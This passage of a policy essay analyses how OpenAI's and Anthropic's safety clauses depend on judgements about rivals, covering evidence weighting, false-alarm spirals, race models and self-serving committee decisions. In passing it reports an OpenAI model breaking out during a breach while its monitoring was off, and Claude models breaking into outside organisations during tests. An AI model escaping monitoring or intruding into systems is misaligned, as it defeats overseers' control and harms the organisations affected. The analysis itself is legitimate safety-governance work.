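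Needless caution may also harm the public, if Anthropic is right that careless developers would then set the pace. If that harm were worth another $800 million in the example, the two mistakes would cost the same and a 50% probability would be enough. But the harm is very hard to estimate, and a company that wanted to relax its safeguards could justify doing so by choosing a large number.

### Which evidence deserves most weight

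The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's dangerous system lacks comparable safeguards, or odds of 1 to 4. To reach 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36.

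An online rumour might be twice as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. One such rumour raises the claim's probability from 20% to 33%. Five independent rumours would together be 32 times as likely if the claim is true, and would raise the probability from 20% to 89%. If all five came from the same anonymous post, however, the probability would still be 33%. Anyone counting news stories about a rival therefore has to find out how many separate sources the stories have.

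A rough ranking, strongest first, would be:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that separate teams have repeated | That a released model gives dangerous help | They can't reach internal controls |
| The rival's own admission | Facts that only the rival knows | It may come late or use the rival's definitions |
| Official findings | Results from access that competitors lack | Competitors may see only a summary |
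| Leaked documents | Internal plans and test results | They may be incomplete, outdated or forged |
| Anonymous reports | That someone makes the claim | Nobody can question the source |
| Benchmark gossip | That a claim is worth checking | It often mixes different test conditions |

The order isn't fixed. A detailed government test of the system in question is better evidence than a vague admission, and a leaked document that experts have authenticated may be better than a summary of an official test. Repeated tests come first because they don't depend on anyone's honesty, but there may be none for an unreleased system.

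An admission is most convincing when it hurts the company that makes it. A developer may exaggerate its model's abilities to attract customers, but it has little reason to invent a failure. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted its monitoring was not running on the model that broke out in the Hugging Face breach. Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

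A rival could reasonably have believed this, but it would have been a poor reason to relax safeguards in late August. OpenAI had been monitoring all of Astra's work with tools since August 7 and had already made the new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The admission was strong evidence about July, but these changes made it much weaker evidence about August.

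It also shows how easily a developer can misjudge a model. OpenAI had its own test results, staff and records and still got the model's abilities wrong, so a competitor with only a customer account should expect to make worse mistakes.

Benchmark gossip comes last because it can mislead. For example, a popular but mismatched comparison of Sol and Astra on ARC-AGI-3 made a jump of about 55 percentage points look like 92.

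### A disputed report about OpenAI's safety team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, so a competitor might have taken the report as a sign that OpenAI's safeguards were weakening. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered the story on August 17 and was updated the next day to add that OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

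Both accounts could be partly true, for example if OpenAI moved many of the staff elsewhere but kept a smaller team under the same name. Later evidence has not settled the matter. In November, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about a model's protections, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This suggests that internal review continued, but it doesn't show who did the preparedness team's work.

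Even if the closure had been confirmed, a competitor would have learned little about the safeguards. The filters, monitoring and protection of the weights could have stayed the same or improved. A competitor would have needed to test the model again to find out whether anything had changed.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. About two months later, in the same November post, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It had disputed the other report almost at once. Both reports came from respected newspapers, so a competitor that went by reputation would have trusted them equally.

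### How a false alarm can make itself true

Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally dangerous systems and the same clause as OpenAI. On an invented scale of 0 to 100, A's safeguards score 80 and B's score 70. Relying on a bad report, A estimates B's safeguards at 40. A then lowers its own to 45, believing they are still more protective than B's.

| Stage | A's safeguards | B's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
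| Before the false alarm | 80 | 70 |
| A relaxes to just above the level it imagines for B | 45 | 70 |
| B sees A's real level and relaxes to just above it | 45 | 50 |

A has now unknowingly broken its promise to stay more protective. The trigger is met for B, because A really does have a dangerous system with much weaker safeguards. If B also decides that relaxing wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it can drop to 50 without breaking the clause. When A next checks, it will find B at 50, close to its original estimate of 40, and may conclude that it was right all along.

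The promise to stay more protective could in principle reverse the fall. A would have to rise above 50, B would then have to rise above A, and so on until one of them had restored its full safeguards. But this works only if each measures the other accurately, and the fall began because A did not measure B accurately.

Publicity might stop the process earlier. Once A had announced the change, as the clause requires, B could answer with evidence that its safeguards really score 70, and A could restore its own. Sending B the evidence and waiting for a reply before relaxing its safeguards would be safer for A, but section 4.3 doesn't require this.

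Developers can also misunderstand each other without a false report. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on international rivalry over AI, warns that "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression." For example, if a developer quietly gave vetted security firms a less restricted model as a careful trial, a rival that saw only the missing refusals might treat them as a trigger for its own response.

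The more developers have such clauses, the more likely it is that one of them will act on a mistake. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter. Over two years, that makes 40 chances for a false alarm, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. To keep that probability below 10%, each developer would have to keep its quarterly chance below about 0.26%.

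This calculation assumes that alarms are independent across developers and quarters, but several companies might believe the same rumour. If all five always made the same mistakes at the same time, there would be only eight separate chances of an alarm in two years, and the probability of at least one would fall to 34%. Each alarm would then mislead all five companies at once, which could be worse than five separate mistakes.

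Anthropic no longer has an explicit clause of this kind. But false alarms could also spread less formally, through OpenAI's ordinary release decisions and Anthropic's arguments based on marginal risk.

### Whether knowing more about rivals makes a race safer

Better information would prevent false alarms, but some formal models of technology races suggest that it can also increase danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

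A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, while a team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster.

If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's lead limits how much safety it chooses. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could win by taking no precautions. More generally, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With less enmity, the second team has less reason to skip precautions, so the leader can be more careful.

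If no team knows any capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same level, *μ*/(*ne*), again up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 80% | 83% |

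Knowing the size of the lead raises the average risk because close races are common. With two teams and full enmity, the risk is 50% when the teams don't know the lead, 40% when they know it is 0.6, and 90% when they know it is 0.1. The lead is less than 0.5 in three races out of four, and in those races knowing it increases the risk. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that extra teams and extra enmity can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

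In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. This is never safer than total ignorance, and it can be more dangerous than full knowledge. For two teams with *μ* and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 50% if neither team knows either capability, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if both know both. So learning about rivals can reduce the risk when teams already know their own capability, as real developers more or less do.

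*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race between states to deploy a dangerous military technology, in which each state must trade safety against performance. It compares races where information about capabilities is unknown, private or public. In the model, a small lead improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and a race is more decisive when a small lead improves that chance by more. For illustration, suppose one side performs 10% better and the odds of victory equal the ratio of performances raised to some power. That side wins 52% of the time if the power is 1, and 72% if it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of victory by more.

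Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities can lead states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners to win if they learn they are close. Similarly, under Anthropic's policy, clear evidence of a lead creates a duty to delay, and news of a close competitor removes it.

A trailing competitor may not behave recklessly, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one is not very capable, the trailing one uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A leader that assumed every weaker rival was reckless would often be wrong.

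All these models greatly simplify the AI business. Several companies can sell powerful systems at once, and some safeguards hardly slow a developer down. A filter for questions about pathogens has little effect on how well an AI system writes software, so removing it might win few customers.

They also deal with information about capabilities, whereas OpenAI's clause depends on safeguards as well. A developer may be tempted to skimp on safety when it learns that a rival is close, but it has one less reason to do so when it learns that the rival is better protected than it seemed. If A had known that B's safeguards scored 70, it would have had no grounds for lowering its own to 45.

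## Judging what a competitor will soon build

Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model depends partly on a forecast. The promise applies only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor "will soon develop" such a model, and it lasts until the company no longer believes it has a "significant lead". Anthropic does not define either phrase in weeks or months, or "imminently", which it uses for its own next highly capable model.

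### How long "soon" is

If Anthropic has such a model today and its nearest rival will have one in two months, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because two months is soon on almost any reading. If the rival needs twelve months, most people in an industry that releases flagship models every few months would call the lead significant. A six-month lead might or might not count as significant.

Waiting also shrinks the lead by a month every month if the rival keeps working. If the nearest rival is *L* months behind, and both phrases mean the same length of time, *S*, the duty can last at most *L* − *S* months.

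| Lead over the nearest rival | Longest delay if *S* is 3 months | Longest delay if *S* is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | none |
| 6 months | 3 months | none |
| 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |

If Anthropic had a six-month lead, one reading would require it to delay for up to three months and the other would require no delay. "Soon" and "significant" could also refer to different lengths of time. If "soon" meant six months and "significant" meant three, an eight-month lead would require Anthropic to delay for up to five months.

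The length of "soon" also determines how confident Anthropic can be. Suppose it has three serious competitors, and each has the same chance every month of developing a highly capable model, with an even chance of doing so within a year. The probability that none of them gets there is 71% over two months, 35% over six and 13% over twelve. The evidence is the same in all three cases. (A constant monthly chance is a simplification, since a company that has just begun a long training run is very unlikely to finish it next week.)

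Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, reports his estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If that estimate is right, the lead scenario could hardly ever apply unless "soon" means a few months at most.

### What released models show

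Public release dates support the first half of that estimate. Epoch AI found that the lead on its capabilities index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median stay in first place was about seven weeks. A rival that overtakes a leader after seven weeks was at most seven weeks behind it in released models. By this measure, a typical lead is closer to two months than to six.

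Developers that are further behind matter less for Anthropic's clause, which depends on the nearest competitor. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four months. In July, the British AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If "soon" means within six months, that range leaves open whether their developers qualify. These lags matter more for OpenAI's clause, under which a single careless developer is enough, and for how long American companies could all wait before a Chinese one caught up.

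The November rankings did not show Anthropic far ahead either. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) put Claude Fable 5.2 at most three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Epoch and Artificial Analysis indices. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 and claims it ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents.

All these figures measure general ability, programming or hacking, but Anthropic's threshold concerns automated AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

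### Models that rivals have not released

A release date shows when a company chose to sell a model, which may be long after the company finished building it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Suppose a rival had finished an equally capable model in April and released it in May. The rival would have appeared a month ahead by release date, although it finished its model two months later.

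The gap between two releases equals the gap between the dates the companies finished their models, plus the time the second company held its model back, minus the time the first did. In the example, that is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 month, so the company that finished second released a month earlier. Outsiders see only the gap between releases. If companies hold models back longer because they worry about safety, release dates will become a worse guide to who is ahead.

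METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models, whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic had finished training three models that competitors could not test in about four months. A forecast for the next six months may need to cover several models that a rival hasn't yet begun to train.

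Including unreleased models can also change the estimated speed of progress. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate for Anthropic rises from about 1.7 times its earlier pace to about 1.9 times when the newest internal models are included. He concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos.

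A competitor's pace matters as much as the amount of work it has left. Suppose a rival still needs six months of work at its old speed to cross the threshold. METR estimated Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times what it was before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the rival had sped up by the same amount, it would need about three months, with a range of two to four months given the interval. A forecaster who knew exactly how much work remained could still be wrong by two months, which is as long as a short lead.

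### What compute, hiring and publications add

Large data centres take a long time to build and are difficult to hide, so competitors can estimate how much computing power a rival will have. Companies that sell shares must also disclose some of their plans. Drawing on Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Such figures can help rule out a competitor that clearly lacks the means to train a leading model, but they are less useful for predicting when a well-equipped one will cross a threshold.

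Anyone tracking only computing power would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and attributed most of it to AI.

Hiring is a poor guide to timing, because new researchers may take months to contribute and a company rarely announces what they work on. But staff numbers and computing power can help explain why a rival has sped up. If a rival's rate of progress doubled just after it doubled its staff and computing power, automation would be a less plausible cause, and the speedup would probably not count towards Anthropic's threshold.

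Publications help least with the facts a forecaster most wants, since a company has good reason to keep those from competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included forecasts of how Anthropic's future models would score, which a rival would have wanted for predicting Anthropic's next model.

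Public targets are easy to misread too. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, but it could reach Anthropic's threshold much earlier, since a doubling of the pace of progress meets that threshold even without a fully automated researcher.

Well-informed people did not predict what METR found. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Their forecasts concerned the whole field or a company that had begun to open its records to outsiders. Forecasts about a rival that discloses nothing are unlikely to be better.

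### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and had to describe its risks to investors beforehand. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that he signed jointly with a bot, compares three versions of the prospectus:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
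- On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened in the past, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research.
- On November 10, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

The November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress.

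Anthropic's definition allows judgments about what a competitor will soon build, since it covers a doubling in the pace of progress that the company will "observe or expect". Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would normally make in two. If a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that use it 3 times as efficiently, the combined gain is 9 times. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

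Counting expected progress helps because test results show a faster pace only after the research behind it has finished. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

The measurements were close to the threshold. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had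 not. After the later and longer assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed.

People with access to Anthropic's confidential data disagreed about whether it had crossed its own threshold in July, and Anthropic admits it missed an earlier acceleration at the time. Anthropic would be even less likely to notice one at OpenAI or Google in time.

### Whether Anthropic was "in the lead"

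The lead scenario applies only if Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to develop one. The November 10 finding doesn't fully settle this, because Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model that crosses it. Anthropic expected the acceleration to come from future models, so the natural reading is that it would "imminently develop" one. But that depends on how far off those models are, and Anthropic could reasonably argue that a model it expects in a year isn't imminent.

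Anthropic probably lacked clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with Anthropic's best released model, and OpenAI rates it High in self-improvement. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build its own successors, though he may have been promoting his company's products. This doesn't show that OpenAI or Google would soon cross Anthropic's threshold, but it makes it difficult to claim clear evidence that they would not.

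Such evidence is also harder to get when a company can meet the threshold because it expects its future models to double the pace of progress. A rival with similar expectations may have met the threshold too, before building such models, so Anthropic would have to know what its rivals expect of their own research.

However, Anthropic might have had a large lead in automated research that did not show in its released models. METR's study covered only Anthropic, and no published study of equal depth shows that its rivals have accelerated as much. But by Amodei's own estimate, a lead of more than a few months over other American developers would be unusual, which makes a large hidden lead less likely.

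### The delay and the release pause

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation on AI and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.
- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
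- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable ones. Safety research is exempt.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the training delay proactive and denied that a security or safety problem had caused it. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. According to Freedom Bunker, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

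These reasons concern Anthropic's own protections, and none requires a finding that competitors are far behind. So they don't show that Anthropic invoked the lead scenario or any other part of Appendix A. They fit better with its general willingness to consider pausing, or with its plans for when it meets the threshold, whatever its rivals do. Those plans include ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and better internal searches for jailbreaks.

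Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary from just before the listing, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The summary does not identify the part, which could equally be Appendix A or the plans tied to the threshold. In its November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

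Anthropic's known statements about competitors in this period are general. In the prospectus, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors. In Freedom Bunker's account, Amodei estimated the usual gaps without naming a company or mentioning the automated-research threshold. His estimates explain why he considers six weeks "very substantial", but they aren't evidence about what any particular rival will build.

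Under Appendix A, which governs the delay in the lead scenario, Anthropic's duty would end if a competitor caught up. The delay announced in November is stricter in that respect, because it depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own security and alignment. But Anthropic chose this delay voluntarily and can presumably end it whenever it wants.

### The critics and Anthropic's answers

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because only the company knew the original start date and will know when training begins. The prospectus of October 26 had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights. The critic accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but notes that the company still released its new Fable and Mythos models on November 9.

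The size of the delay is also in dispute. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, less than a quarter of a six-month lead and about an eighth of a one-year lead. Tech Trenches contrasts the six weeks with the four months that Anthropic held back Mythos. Amodei had written in October that holding it back probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His remark is unusually useful to a forecaster because it is a developer's own estimate of its lead, although he made it months after the event.

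Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. On November 18, the day before the listing, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute issued a statement accusing it of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling prospective investors that recursive self-improvement was its competitive advantage. Techkoll notes that this account of Anthropic's private position is Tegmark's own claim. Mowshowitz reached a related conclusion from the prospectus. He read Anthropic as claiming that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, and that most of the slowing down must happen across the whole industry. The steps Anthropic took on November 30 go somewhat further than he had expected, because it did not wait for anyone else.

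In his response to the later essay, thezvi asks for a much better safety case, which is close to the strong safety argument the lead scenario would require. He also thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, and so there is more room to slow down.

Anthropic answered the complaints about secrecy before it announced the pause. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to check. But he argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised a report in the following weeks on where Anthropic stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

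Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and would let a qualified agency extend the wait.

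With a common waiting period, the companies it covered would largely not need to forecast one another's progress. If two companies two months apart both wait 90 days, they are still two months apart, and neither needs to know which is ahead. But Chinese developers would presumably not have to wait. If they kept their pace, one 90-day wait could use up half of a six-month lead, and several in a row could use up all of it, so Congress would still need an estimate of how soon a Chinese competitor could catch up.

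## Developers as judges of their own trigger

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies leave each company to decide for itself whether the facts about a rival satisfy their clauses. Each company has incomplete evidence about its competitor and stands to gain or lose from what it decides.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses ("OpenAI Leadership"), makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision.

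In section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes only that "we" must confirm the facts about a competitor, so the ordinary procedure presumably applies. The Safety Advisory Group has limited independence in that procedure. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed, and can decide without the group.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

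| | OpenAI (version 2) | Anthropic (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and other staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else must approve | Nobody, though the board can reverse the decision | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who can change the policy | Leadership, after the group's recommendation | Board, after consulting the Trust |

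Anthropic needs the extra approval to justify proceeding on the grounds that rivals are dangerous, but not to find that a rival is too close for the lead scenario to apply. Either finding can let it avoid a delay. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is too close, or who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which probably include both decisions.

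### The charge of self-serving judgement

Critics can argue that a developer benefits from one answer, that the evidence allows more than one, and that people tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour. If all three claims are true, developers will reach the answer that benefits them too often, even if nobody lies.

If they judged that a competitor's system was comparable and lacked comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax burdensome safeguards and Anthropic could avoid a delay. Amodei describes the burden of one safeguard in a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He says Anthropic's biology filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them. He also says competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

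To use its clause, OpenAI would have to announce publicly that it was lowering its safeguards, which might attract regulators and bad press. That risk weakens the incentive to find the trigger met, but the savings still provide one.

Evidence about rivals' models leaves much room for interpretation, and so does some of the evidence companies have about their own. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to some unpublished material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. This criticism of the reasoning doesn't mean that the risk was high.

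### Experiments on litigants

The best-known evidence that people read ambiguous facts in their own favour comes from bargaining experiments. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) gave pairs of students the same file from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. They randomly made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant.

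Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what a judge who had read the file had awarded, and earned a small bonus if the guess was within $5,000 of the actual award. The plaintiffs' guesses were still $14,527 higher on average than the defendants'. Their estimates of what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement were $17,709 higher than the defendants'.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues varied whether the students learned their roles before or after reading the file. When they learned them before, the two sides' guesses differed by $18,555 and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned them after, the guesses differed by $6,936 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people read the evidence, and a developer always knows which side it is on before it reads anything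 about a rival.

Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help much. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein report that students who learned about it expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Having students list the weaknesses in their own case helped far more. It cut the difference between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,674, and the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%.

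Eigen and Listokin found a similar bias outside the laboratory in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (2012). They surveyed law students after a school had randomly assigned them a side to argue in a practice appeal. The students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured their assigned side. The study did not exactly repeat the earlier experiments.

### From students to company committees

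Company committees differ from these students in ways that could make the bias smaller or larger. Their members are experts, have weeks instead of minutes, and may damage their reputations if they are wrong. Some of them work on safety and may want the stricter answer. But they have far more at stake than a few dollars, and they may depend on the chief executive for their jobs. The litigants also faced an opponent with the opposite bias, whereas nobody in OpenAI's procedure speaks for the rival.

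Deciding as a group is no sure cure. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed research comparing individuals with groups and found that groups sometimes reduce a bias and sometimes increase it. Simple arithmetic shows how both can happen. Suppose the convenient answer is wrong, and each of five committee members independently has the same chance of accepting it:

| Chance that each member accepts it | A majority accepts it | All five accept it |
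|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 70% | 84% | 17% |

A majority vote increases the bias when most members lean towards the wrong answer, and reduces it when most lean away. Letting any member block the decision would help in every row, but members of OpenAI's group have no such power. If the chair decides alone, the chance of a wrong answer is the chair's own.

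Anthropic requires both the board and the Trust to approve, which works more like a veto. If the executives, the board and the Trust each had an independent 60% chance of accepting a wrong argument, all three would accept it only 22% of the time. But they read the same draft by the same staff, so they could easily make the same mistake.

Two episodes at Anthropic show that companies sometimes judge themselves too favourably. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the August Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's filters and downgraded its February verdict. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. That looks more like ignorance than bias, and Anthropic disclosed the gap against its own interest. But a company that overrated its filters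 for months could also be wrong to claim they are stronger than a rival's.

The other episode more closely resembles the experiments. After Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this claim, and Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

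Bias in a company's favour is a risk, but it doesn't determine every finding. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity before it had established this, even though the announcement brought restrictions on OpenAI's own work.

### What an escape clause rewards

Incentives can distort the judgement too. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's old escape clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small, whether or not that was true.

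A developer could get a favorable estimate without inventing a number, by choosing among reasonable methods. Suppose it may relax its safeguards only if it estimates that this adds less than 5% to the total risk. The true figure is 8%, and reasonable methods give estimates that scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A single method chosen in advance would give a figure below 5% about 16% of the time. If the developer tries five independent methods and relies on the lowest result, that result will be below 5% 58% of the time.

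Outsiders who saw only the published method might find nothing wrong with it, even if the developer chose it after seeing the results. Choosing the method before seeing any results would prevent this, but neither company's policy requires it.

A developer can also change the rule. Williams and Freund list three options Anthropic had: pause when it couldn't meet its own standard, use the escape clause, or drop the promise to pause and explain why. Anthropic chose the third in February 2026, so it never had to defend a finding about a particular competitor. Williams and Freund prefer this to a promise the company would not have kept, but they worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

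Anthropic has since revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Its August report lists both changes, so readers can at least compare the old definitions with the new ones. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه* reports that by early November Anthropic was considering further changes to the policy to keep humans in control of developing its frontier models.

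### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has long thought that such commitments need an escape clause. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he suggested that a developer might stop keeping its commitments if someone who ignored such commitments was close to building more capable models.

He defends the new policy by arguing that the old one gave Anthropic the wrong incentives. If the company found that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to build very expensive protections or pause, so it had a reason not to find that. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report a high risk without automatically having to stop, so it loses less by being honest. It publishes its reasoning for outsiders to criticise.

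Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its threshold for automated research is some evidence for this view, but it is weaker than it looks because the statement appeared in a prospectus, where leaving out a known risk could have led to lawsuits. Some sceptics quoted by Elbadil had also seen marketing in an earlier version's warning that AI might soon speed up its own development.

The new policy removes only part of the problem. Anthropic still has a reason not to conclude that it is clearly in the lead, because it would then have to delay. It also still benefits from arguing that its rivals are about as dangerous as it is.

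Publishing a frank report may also achieve less than pausing. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would show that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might prompt governments to act. Reporting an unacceptable risk and then defending the model's release would probably not have the same effect. They also describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

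Other critics of the change argue that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when the time comes to honor it, and that some people chose their careers relying on the old promise. Karnofsky answers that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change a great deal.

### The case against trusting Anthropic's judgement

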